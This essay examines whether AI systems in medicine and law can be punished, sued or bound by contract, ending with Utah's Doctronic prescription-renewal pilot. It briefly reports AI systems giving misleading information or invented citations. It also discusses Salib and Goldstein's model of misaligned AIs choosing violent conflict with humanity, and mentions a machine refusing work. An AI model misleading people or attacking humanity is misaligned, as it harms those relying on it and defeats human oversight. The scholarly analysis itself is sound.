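In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom to punish if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it out did not control its choice, so both might be innocent. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that people can't hold it responsible unless the idea of punishing it makes sense.

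He considers docking its wages, restraining it, damaging it and destroying it. In his view, none of these would be punishment unless it made the machine suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. His test is whether people who later discovered that the machine was innocent would think they had done it a serious wrong and owed it something. Nobody would think this about a robot with unoiled gears.

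Sparrow compares advanced weapons to child soldiers, who choose for themselves whom to shoot but don't understand enough to deserve punishment for it. The adults who command these children don't fully control them. Sparrow thinks that for the foreseeable future, advanced weapons will act too independently for anyone else to be fairly held responsible for what they do, yet won't be capable enough to be held responsible themselves.

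He adds that a machine capable of real suffering would defeat the purpose of robot armies, which is to avoid putting anyone who matters in danger. This part of the argument doesn't carry over well to medicine and law. Hospitals want software because it is cheap, fast or accurate, and renewing prescriptions would not in itself endanger a machine that could suffer. The machine might have other claims on the hospital, including a claim to refuse the work.

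Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, replies that Sparrow never asks why punishment should hurt. Suppose engineers build a robot that feels no pain but has "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and then changes how it will act in future. Cogley concedes that, strictly speaking, nobody can punish something they can't harm, so he uses "punishment*" for doing the same things to such a robot. He argues that this would still teach the robot, condemn what it did and help to restore trust. He thinks people need the pain of guilt to learn, and that it would be better if a robot could learn without it.

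This argument is persuasive about learning, but it also makes punishment look unnecessary. If the aim is for the clinic's model to check pharmacy records, its developer can retrain it on examples of checked records without holding a hearing or declaring the model guilty. Punishing people is partly a clumsy substitute for changing their behaviour this directly.

Cogley is less convincing about retribution. He suggests that people who want to hurt a wrongdoer simply because they enjoy it should give up that desire, but few retributivists would say they want punishment for that reason. They hold that a surgeon who operates drunk deserves to lose something even if nobody enjoys it and it does no further good. They also think the loss must matter to the person who bears it, and whether anything matters to a machine depends on disputed claims about its mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Nautilus'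 *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea*, ties consciousness to living bodies, which would rule out today's software, but he grants that other theories are much less restrictive.

Even a conscious machine would be hard to punish fairly. A malpractice case can take years. A doctor who appears before a tribunal three years after an operation is clearly the person who performed it, but a developer may have replaced the software several times since the error. Thousands of copies may also have been running at the time, only one of which made the error. If the board deletes them all, it is not obvious that most of them deserved it.

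Public condemnation falls somewhere between prevention and retribution. If the audience is the public, the target's feelings don't matter much. Medieval courts condemned pigs for murder, as Cogley mentions, and the villagers could presumably understand the condemnation even though the pigs could not. A medical board that bans a model after a death can likewise make clear that the death was unacceptable. But some philosophers, notably Antony Duff, think that punishment should also address offenders and bring them to repent. A language model can write a moving apology on request, so its apology is poor evidence that it has repented.

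### Wanting someone to blame

The injured man may still want somebody punished for that week, even if he is compensated. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this wish will increasingly go unmet as robots cause more of the harm. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to. When a robot caused the harm, victims will find no such wrongdoer, because robots don't meet the conditions for blame. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

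Danaher thinks a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it, is harder to close than a gap in liability. An insurer can pay damages that someone else owes, but it can't deserve punishment in their place. One danger, as Cogley summarises Danaher, is that people will scapegoat a programmer or manufacturer who did nothing wrong. Something similar may already have happened to machines. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans owned by a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres.

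Danaher's prediction partly depends on whether people want to punish machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and checked their findings with a demographically representative sample of 244 more. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under human supervision or fully autonomously.

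Participants rated how much punishment machines and humans deserved on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. Machines averaged 1.42 and humans 2.41. The gap was wider for awareness, at 0.54 for machines and 1.92 for humans. So participants thought machines deserved a fair amount of punishment despite considering them barely aware of their actions.

They also doubted that punishing a machine would do much good. On a scale from -2 to 2, where negative numbers meant disagreement, their average rating was -0.89 for whether punishment would achieve retribution and -0.75 for whether it would deter the machine. They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55), but they didn't want to give machines the assets that a fine would require (-0.96).

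Participants who believed that punishment would deter machines wanted somewhat more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who believed it would serve as retribution (0.28). Believing that the machine could learn had practically no correlation with wanting to punish it, which suggests that participants did not mainly want to correct the machine.

These results support only part of Danaher's argument. Participants did want to punish the machine to some extent, but they didn't expect this to achieve retribution. They also thought that the people and companies around the machine deserved punishment. The survey is from 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and the participants had not suffered the harm themselves. Someone who had been through the withdrawal might answer differently.

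Cogley expects people to find it satisfying to punish robots that seem to make moral decisions. He cites an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by an experimenter, judged a game. Robovie wrongly insisted that participants had found only five items, when they had found at least seven and so had won. Afterwards, 65% of participants held Robovie at least partly accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable. A manufacturer could presumably exploit this reaction by designing a machine that people would readily blame instead of the manufacturer.

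### Convicting a machine

Convicting a machine might be useful to the law whether or not the machine can feel anything. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, considers this possibility for cases where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person and no human behind it has committed one. The usual objection is that a machine has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that companies don't have minds of their own either, yet courts convict them by attributing their employees' states of mind to them, and that some offences don't require a guilty mind.

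"Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction" (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) accepts that convicting an AI could bring real benefits, including general deterrence and a public statement that the victim was wronged. It still argues against the idea, because punishing AI could be costly and would require radical changes to the law. It favors modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

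That seems right for medicine and law, where there is usually a clinic, court or developer to hold responsible. The comparison with companies is also weakest in the cases that interested Abbott and Sarch, where no human did anything wrong. When a company is convicted of fraud, some employee normally intended to deceive. In these cases, there is no guilty human state of mind to attribute to the machine.

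### A judge whom nobody could sue

This matters to the argument against machines in these roles only if doctors and judges have to be punishable. A recent case in Nevada shows how little power the people who appear before a judge may have to punish her.

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, filed five motions in a family court. Judge Mari Parlade denied them all in one document and called them frivolous for lacking a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. Yona recounts in *No Can Sue* that he took this as proof that AI had reviewed the motions and that the judge hadn't checked the result. This is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted the resulting lawsuit as at least his tenth in federal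 court over state court matters.

Phillips argued that judicial immunity didn't apply, because a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on August 12, 2026, the federal court disagreed and dismissed the case. The court asked whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before her, and whether it arose from dealings with her in her official capacity (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*). Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily passes this test, and none of the criteria concerns how the judge reached her decision.

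The court held only that Phillips could not sue Parlade over this ruling. It did not decide whether she had used AI or whether judges may delegate rulings to AI. Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation of AI use.

Judicial immunity does not cover what a judge does outside the judicial role. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a suit over a "mock trial" that a judge held for a visitor after the court's session had ended. The appeals court agreed that the judge had plausibly been acting as a lecturer or teacher, so immunity did not block the claim at that stage.

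Immunity from damages doesn't protect a judge from appeals or discipline. In May 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court, in *In re Joseph Slaven, Judge* (2026), conditionally suspended a district judge without pay for six years. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports a New York proposal to make citing nonexistent laws or cases in a judge's order misconduct. The state's conduct commission would decide how culpable the judge was and whether the error had affected the outcome.

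So far, judges who have issued orders containing AI errors have tended to suffer embarrassment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that two federal judges withdrew opinions containing invented citations and apologised after a senator wrote to them. An intern and a law clerk had used the AI. Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that a prosecutor took the blame when fictitious citations appeared in a judge's order. Georgia's Supreme Court barred her from appearing before it for six months.

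Judges are rarely disciplined. Michigan's commission resolved 556 grievances against 180 judges in 2025 and privately disciplined 14, according to USA TODAY Network's *Michigan judicial misconduct report details private discipline in 2025* (2026). These numbers don't show that the commission is lax, since a mistaken ruling isn't usually misconduct, but they do suggest that most bad rulings are for appeal courts to correct. An appeal court can reverse a machine's ruling without punishing anything.

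If "punishable" means "open to discipline and removal", a machine meets part of the requirement, because a court can stop using it. It can't lose a salary or a reputation that it cares about, but some humans have little to lose either. Cogley discusses Stephen Kershnar's argument that a dying person may still use force to defend others, even though nobody will be able to hold her to account for a mistake. Similarly, threats to a judge's career no longer matter if she has a month to live, but she is still a judge and her rulings are valid.

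A defender of the premise can answer that the dying judge would still deserve punishment if she took a bribe, even if she died before anyone could impose it. That is fair, but it changes the premise to say that the role requires someone who can deserve punishment, whether or not the threat of it has any effect. The case against machines would then depend on retribution, the aim of punishment most closely tied to disputed claims about their minds.

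The threat of punishment does matter for misconduct that an appeal is unlikely to uncover. A judge who gives a father custody because he is an old friend can write impeccable reasons for her decision, and no later event will prove her wrong. Fear of disgrace if the friendship comes out helps deter judges from doing this. Custody software isn't influenced by friendship, but its maker could bias it towards fathers and hide this just as well, and the person responsible could then be punished.

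## Can a machine be bound by a contract?

Suppose the man with back pain and his doctor agree that she will reduce his opioids over six weeks, but she stops them after two. He can hold her, or the practice that employs her, to that agreement. If the clinic's language model had made the same arrangement, he could still bring a claim against the clinic, but not against the model, because a model can't have legal obligations.

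The argument against using machines as doctors or judges says they are disqualified because they can't be bound by a contract. Whether that disqualifies them depends on what a party to a contract needs, and on whether doctors and judges do their work by contract at all.

### What a party needs

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Each party needs a legal identity so that it can be named in the agreement and in any claim that arises from it. Each party also needs the capacity to take on duties, which a legal identity doesn't guarantee. Children are legal persons, but, as *Legal Personhood for Models* points out, they often can't be parties to contracts. In most American states, a seventeen-year-old who signs a gym contract can void it, but the gym can't.

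The other two requirements are practical. The party needs money or insurance, because a contract with someone who has neither can be valid but is worth little to the person who relies on it. The party also has to last as long as the duty does, or leave somebody who takes over the duty. A company can sign a thirty-year lease even if none of its directors expects to be there at the end.

None of these four things requires feelings, and companies have all of them. The clinic's model has none in its own right. Insurance is the easiest to arrange, but a company has to take out the policy. An insurer has already written malpractice cover for an AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah.

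### A doctor's contract and a judge's oath

A private doctor and a paying patient have a contract, even if it is unwritten. But many doctors treat people without one. Patients of Britain's National Health Service generally have no contract with their doctors and sue in negligence when something goes wrong. An unconscious woman who arrives by ambulance has agreed to nothing, but the surgeon who operates on her is still her doctor. American malpractice suits also rest mostly on negligence, which concerns a duty the law imposes whether or not the doctor agreed to it.

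Arbitrators fit the premise better. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the two sides in a dispute choose and pay, and whose decision the courts will usually enforce. Her authority comes from their agreement. By accepting the job, she takes on duties to both sides, such as disclosing that she once worked for one of them.

*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) defends automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. If two companies agreed to let software settle their disputes, the main agreement would be between them, and the software wouldn't have to be a party to it. Companies already use published price indexes to determine how much one owes the other. The software's supplier could promise to keep the papers confidential and to disclose if either side was also a customer. Some legal systems would still not recognise the arrangement. French law, for instance,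 allows only a human being to arbitrate a domestic dispute.

A public judge is bound only by her oath and the law of her office. It would be alarming if she also had a contract with the people in front of her, because a judge who made a private deal with the father in a custody case would be taking a bribe.

A defender of the premise could reply that the role needs someone who can take on a duty, and that a contract and an oath are two ways of doing so. This premise is better, but an oath both marks the moment when the duties of the office begin to apply to a particular person and appeals to her conscience. A legislature could set that moment for a machine by statute, without a ceremony, but it couldn't give the machine a conscience.

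American courts don't treat the oath as indispensable, though. Under the "de facto officer" doctrine, they have often upheld the rulings of judges whose appointment or oath turned out to be defective. These judges had been openly doing the job, and the courts thought undoing all their decisions would be worse than letting them stand.

### Software that signs for its owner

Software has been making contracts for decades without being a party to them. When a pharmacy runs low on insulin and its stock system orders more from a wholesaler's system, the two companies have a contract, although nobody at either has looked at the order. Almost every American state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which covers such cases. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state's version of the rule, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual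 was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

The word "agent" is misleading here. A human agent, such as a real estate agent, is a legal person who can be sued for exceeding her instructions, but the official comments on the uniform act treat an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines AI agents that buy market data for a start-up and go to court if the seller doesn't deliver. Under present law, the start-up would be both the buyer and the claimant.

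The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template for national laws from the United Nations' trade law commission, takes the same approach to AI. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, and that person can't disown them merely because the result was unexpected.

An optional article makes an exception for actions that the user couldn't reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if they knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A patient probably couldn't hold a clinic to its software's offer of a hip replacement for four dollars, for example, but probably could hold it to an ordinary appointment they had accepted at last year's price.

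Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. When Moffatt applied, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered a $200 coupon instead of the refund.

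Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

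Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies, and did not hold that a chatbot's promise binds its owner as a contract. The distinction made little difference to Moffatt, because the tribunal used the promised fare to work out the loss. It might matter to the man with back pain. If the model promised him a six-week reduction and then broke off, the clinic could defend a negligence claim by showing that it had chosen and tested the model carefully. That would not normally be a defence to a claim for breach of contract.

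A patient can enforce a promise made by a machine as long as a person or organization is legally responsible for that promise. The case for making the machine itself a party to the contract is strongest when no person or organization is responsible.

### Arresting a ship

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that a legislature could let an AI make contracts and pay damages without protecting it from deletion or deciding whether it is conscious. They point out that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, which a legislature can assign separately. Companies can own property and sue, but they can't vote. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017, with guardians to look after its interests.

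Their main model is the arrest of ships. A ship can do enormous damage in a foreign port while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Maritime law lets the injured party bring a claim against the ship itself, without anyone having to believe that the ship did something wrong. A court officer detains the ship, and if nobody appears to defend the claim and pay, the court can sell it and use the proceeds to pay the claim.

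Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human to sue. They suggest giving such a system an "address", a registered name to which claims and penalties can attach. It might also have to hold money in escrow, like the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's liability. A court could seize the money, or suspend the registration so that the AI could no longer trade lawfully.

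The comparison with ships is helpful but limited. Seizing a ship works because it is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, but a copy of a program may be worth nothing at auction, and detaining it is pointless if another copy is running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues deal with this by making the registration the asset that a court seizes, which works only if customers refuse to deal with unregistered systems.

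Shipowners also usually respond to an arrest by posting security so that the ship can sail. In practice, the arrest is mostly a way of making an absent owner pay. The injured man can find both the clinic and its supplier without an arrest.

Leibo and colleagues think it wouldn't be enough to require every AI to have a human or company as its sponsor. The sponsor might escape liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen what the system did, or it might die, dissolve or be untraceable. Legislators can fix the first problem, as UNCITRAL's rule about unexpected results does for contracts. The second is serious for an AI loose on the internet, but a hospital or court can avoid it by switching off any system whose sponsor has disappeared.

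### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would go further and give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Like Leibo and colleagues, they make no claim about consciousness. They are concerned that AI systems as capable as people, with goals that people don't share, might end up in violent conflict with humanity.

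They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would do better if neither did. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, rather than an agreement not to fight. A no-fighting agreement wouldn't help, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Without enforceable contracts, trade is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. Someone who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, while an honest exchange gives each of them 3. Once a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings in only 2,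 which is less than the 3 from an honest exchange.

Each exchange gains a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but trade can continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

This calculation ignores discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − d), however long trade lasts. This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never exceeds 3,000, and attacking yields more. The numbers are only illustrative, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on both sides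 expecting the arrangement to last.

Most of Salib and Goldstein's argument is about war between humans and AIs, so it has little bearing on a system that renews prescriptions in a clinic, but their point about penalties is relevant. They argue that threatening an AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects its owner to switch it off. An AI with property could lose some of it for a small failure and more for a large one. If the system responds to such losses at all, a court would then have a penalty between a warning and deletion.

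Custody software that owns nothing has no financial stake in any case. If it earned money and bought computing time, it could have conflicts of interest, and somebody would have to check, for example, whether its supplier employed the father. Human judges have investments too, and they deal with conflicts by disclosing their investments and stepping aside. But it would be odd to create conflicts deliberately, just to give the software something to lose.

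### The empty defendant

Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most detailed case against giving robots legal personhood in 2017. They agree that legal personhood is a useful fiction, and that a legislature can divide it up and give some of it to a robot. They object because of what people would do with a robot's legal personhood.

Their main worry is that owners would use robots to avoid liability. A firm with a risky line of business could have a robot carry it out in the robot's own name, keep little money in the robot's account, and leave victims to sue the robot. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and make its owners pay, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. If no human directs the robot any more, there may be no one else for a court to hold liable.

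A legislature could make the firm put money into the robot's account at the start, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point out that the money could be taken out just as easily. When people can't pay, the law can hold them accountable in other ways, from apologies to prison, but these would be unavailable or useless against a robot.

They support this with the case of the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states set up and used to try to control the world tin market. The council borrowed heavily, and when the price of tin collapsed in 1985, it couldn't pay its debts. The creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court held that only the council owed the money, because it was a legal person separate from its members. The states later agreed to a settlement that covered part of the creditors' losses.

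Conversely, the United Nations is a legal person with plenty of money, but people it injures have no reliable way to sue it. Bryson and her co-authors expect "electronic persons" to produce both kinds of failure, because courts would have no precedents for dealing with them.

A defender of personhood could answer that the AI should be liable in addition to its owner. Say the man's withdrawal causes a seizure that leaves him needing $3 million of care, and the model has a $1 million fund. If the model is the only defendant, he is $2 million short. If the clinic is also liable, he can recover everything, but the model's personhood gives him very little that compulsory insurance wouldn't. He might get the first million sooner, but that is a modest benefit for such a large change in the law, and a fund could pay out just as quickly without making the model a person.

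### "Electronic persons" in Europe

Bryson and her colleagues were responding to the European Parliament. In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

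In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the proposal to give robots legal personality. They argued that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that neither the legal status of humans nor that of companies was a suitable model, because a company has people who direct it. Supporters answered that they had only meant something like a company's status, which nobody confuses with human rights. The European Commission didn't take up the idea, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

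The dispute has since moved to the United States. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, and that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that Tennessee has also enacted such a law.

The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, gave much the same reason as Bryson and her co-authors. He wanted to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The Regulatory Review criticises such laws for closing the question permanently, although a later legislature could repeal any of them. Several of the bills also declare that AI can't be conscious, which has no bearing on who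 should pay for an accident.

### Replaced before the appeal

Even a machine with a name, duties and money might not last long enough to keep its commitments. *What is it like to be a Judge* calls this the versioning problem. The model that decides a case today may be retrained or replaced before the appeal, whereas a human judge keeps the same conscience for decades. The paper concludes that you cannot bind something so impermanent.

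One argument that AI systems cannot be held accountable uses the historical example of the feoffee to uses, a medieval English landholder who held land for someone else's benefit. The ordinary courts treated him as the owner, but the Court of Chancery made him honour the arrangement because breaking it would be against conscience. On this account, accountability requires a conscience that persists, and an AI system has none.

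But the arrangements continued after feoffees died. Landowners usually appointed several at once so that the others could carry on if one died, and Chancery came to enforce the duty against a dead feoffee's heir, even though the heir had made no promise.

Judges also die and retire, but appeals against their rulings still go ahead because the higher court examines the reasons and the record. If it sends the case back, a different judge can hear it. American law does require a judge to be in office when a decision comes out, though the vote stands if the judge dies afterwards. In *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), the US Supreme Court set aside an appeals court ruling that counted the vote of Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who had died eleven days before the ruling came out.

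Under company law, when two companies merge, the surviving company takes on the debts and contracts of the one that disappears. A statute could likewise bind each new version of a model to the previous version's commitments.

Some owners would try to get round this. People who run a company into debt sometimes close it and open a near-identical one without the debts, known as a phoenix company. An AI's owner could do the same by copying the system under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore want registrars to distinguish new systems from continuations of old ones, for example by checking whether stored data or access keys have carried over. An operator with a record of penalties might be allowed to register new systems only on probation.

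Version records address the objection more directly. A registrar can store a code hash, a short fingerprint of the program that changes if anyone alters the file. If the court has also kept the program, its settings and the evidence it used, an expert can rerun the decision years later.

However, the court has to secure the copy in advance. Many organisations rent language models over the internet without holding the files, and suppliers regularly retire old versions. A court that wanted to rerun its decisions later would have to make the supplier deposit each version with a third party.

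The ability to make contracts wouldn't give a machine a conscience. Companies make binding contracts without having one. *What is it like to be a Judge* argues that where a ruling does irreversible harm, as when someone goes to prison, the law requires an answerable mind behind it. That may be right, but a machine wouldn't gain such a mind by being able to make contracts.

Replacing a model causes a more ordinary problem for unfinished duties. If the supplier updates the clinic's model in the third week of the man's six-week reduction, the new version needs a record of the old one's commitments and has to keep them. Clinics face the same problem when a doctor goes on leave, and they handle it by having a colleague read her notes. With software, a failed handover could cut off, on the same day, every patient who is partway through a reduction.

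## Utah's AI prescription renewals: who answers for an error?

The man with back pain couldn't get his opioids from Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah, because it doesn't handle controlled drugs. He could use it to renew baclofen, a muscle relaxant, for $4. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the service as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. Utah therefore had to settle in practice who could challenge the software, who could stop it, and who would pay if it hurt someone.

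The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the final version, which the state and the company signed in October 2025. The first renewals followed in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), a month before the public heard about them.

### From the selfie to the pharmacy

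A woman with an irregular heartbeat might use Doctronic to renew apixaban, a blood thinner on its list of about 190 drugs. Before discussing her prescription, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and how she can complain to the state. She confirms that she is in Utah and shares a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). She then photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks that the name on the label is hers and reads the drug and dose. It also searches Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, and refers her to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

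The software then asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects or new medical problems. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If they don't, it refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fortune (2026) that the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

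The woman can change the service's decision by telling it something new, but a human has to take over if she wants to change her treatment, such as by lowering a dose or coming off a drug gradually.

The software's decisions depend heavily on what the patient tells it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes an analysis by Jaiswal and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine that August. They found nothing in the public documents to show that the software had access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and they pointed out that its rules can't refer a case to a doctor based on information it doesn't have.

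The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) had already noted in a May memorandum that a doctor may have stopped a drug at a recent visit although the dispensing data still show an active prescription. It decided against requiring full medical records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them might lose access to the service. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that the company record the reasons of those who refused.

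### How many renewals does a doctor check?

Accounts of the pilot differ on which requests doctors check before anything goes to a pharmacy. Nonalgorithmic says they check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says they check those from the first 250 patients. Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's own proposal, confirms that the limit is 250 patients, whatever drugs they take.

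In Phase One, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a doctor still reviews every renewal, but only after the pharmacy receives it. In Phase Three, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

It matters a great deal whether the 250 are patients overall or requests in each drug group. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes, so 250 requests in each would come to 2,250 or more. If the 250 are patients, nearly all of them could be taking blood pressure pills. The software could then start renewing blood thinners without prior approval after doctors had checked only a handful of its blood thinner decisions.

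The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no pass mark. State officials told the medical board in April that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before leaving Phase One, so reaching 250 patients was apparently not enough. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

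In Phase One, a human signs off on each renewal. From Phase Two onwards, the software alone decides the cases it doesn't refer, and doctors audit its work. Suppose that in Phase Three a fault leads to ten wrong renewals in a month. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If they review 10%, the chance is about 65%. At these rates, the chance that a doctor will review any particular patient's renewal is at most one in ten, and the patient may have been taking the pills for weeks by the time of the review. Doctronic also promised to have a language model review every conversation, which could catch more errors unless both models tend to miss the same things.

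### What Utah waived

Practising medicine without a licence is normally unlawful in Utah. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's renewals as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

Each renewal has a named human prescriber, but the Division agreed not to discipline that person merely for being named, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or with other health professionals. In Phase Three, a patient could therefore receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never seen it and whose licence is not at risk. The waiver probably wouldn't protect a doctor who reviews and approves a renewal in Phase One, because she does more than provide her name.

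Utah's telehealth law requires providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but the agreement also exempts Doctronic's software from this duty. The company promised to log every decision point for review. But if the state can inspect the log and the patient can't get a copy, she has less to show a second doctor or a lawyer than she would after an ordinary appointment.

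Under the agreement, injured patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic, which is "fully responsible" for running and monitoring its system. The company must also cover any costs to the two state agencies from claims over its work. Federal law, which Utah can't change, still applies, and Perrone notes that both federal and state law limit prescribing to licensed professionals.

Each month, Doctronic must tell the AI office how many requests its software accepted and denied, how often reviewing doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also supply a random sample of cases with the names removed. It has to report any harm from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. A patient who starts bleeding will probably go to an emergency room, and it may not occur to anyone there to tell Doctronic.

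Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the medical board cannot. The original term was twelve months, and it could be extended once by up to twelve more.

### The insurance and the small print

Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. A malpractice policy generally pays what the insured legally owes, so a patient benefits only if she can first establish that Doctronic is liable. eMarketer, citing Politico, therefore overstated the policy's effect when it wrote that the policy holds the technology to the same accountability standard as a human doctor.

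Doctronic's terms of service made it harder to hold the company liable for an error. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed the terms for its May memorandum, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so her claim would be capped at $200, which might be less than the cost of an ambulance ride.

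The office objected that Doctronic was, in practice, exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for renewals, lifting both the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still described a denial and a cap at the end of August, though they may have written their article before any change. They also found that the terms required individual arbitration, so a patient couldn't go to court or join other patients in a claim.

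American courts sometimes refuse to enforce liability waivers. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court struck down a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission. That decision doesn't bind Utah courts, and a patient making the same argument there would have to defeat the waiver before a court considered her treatment.

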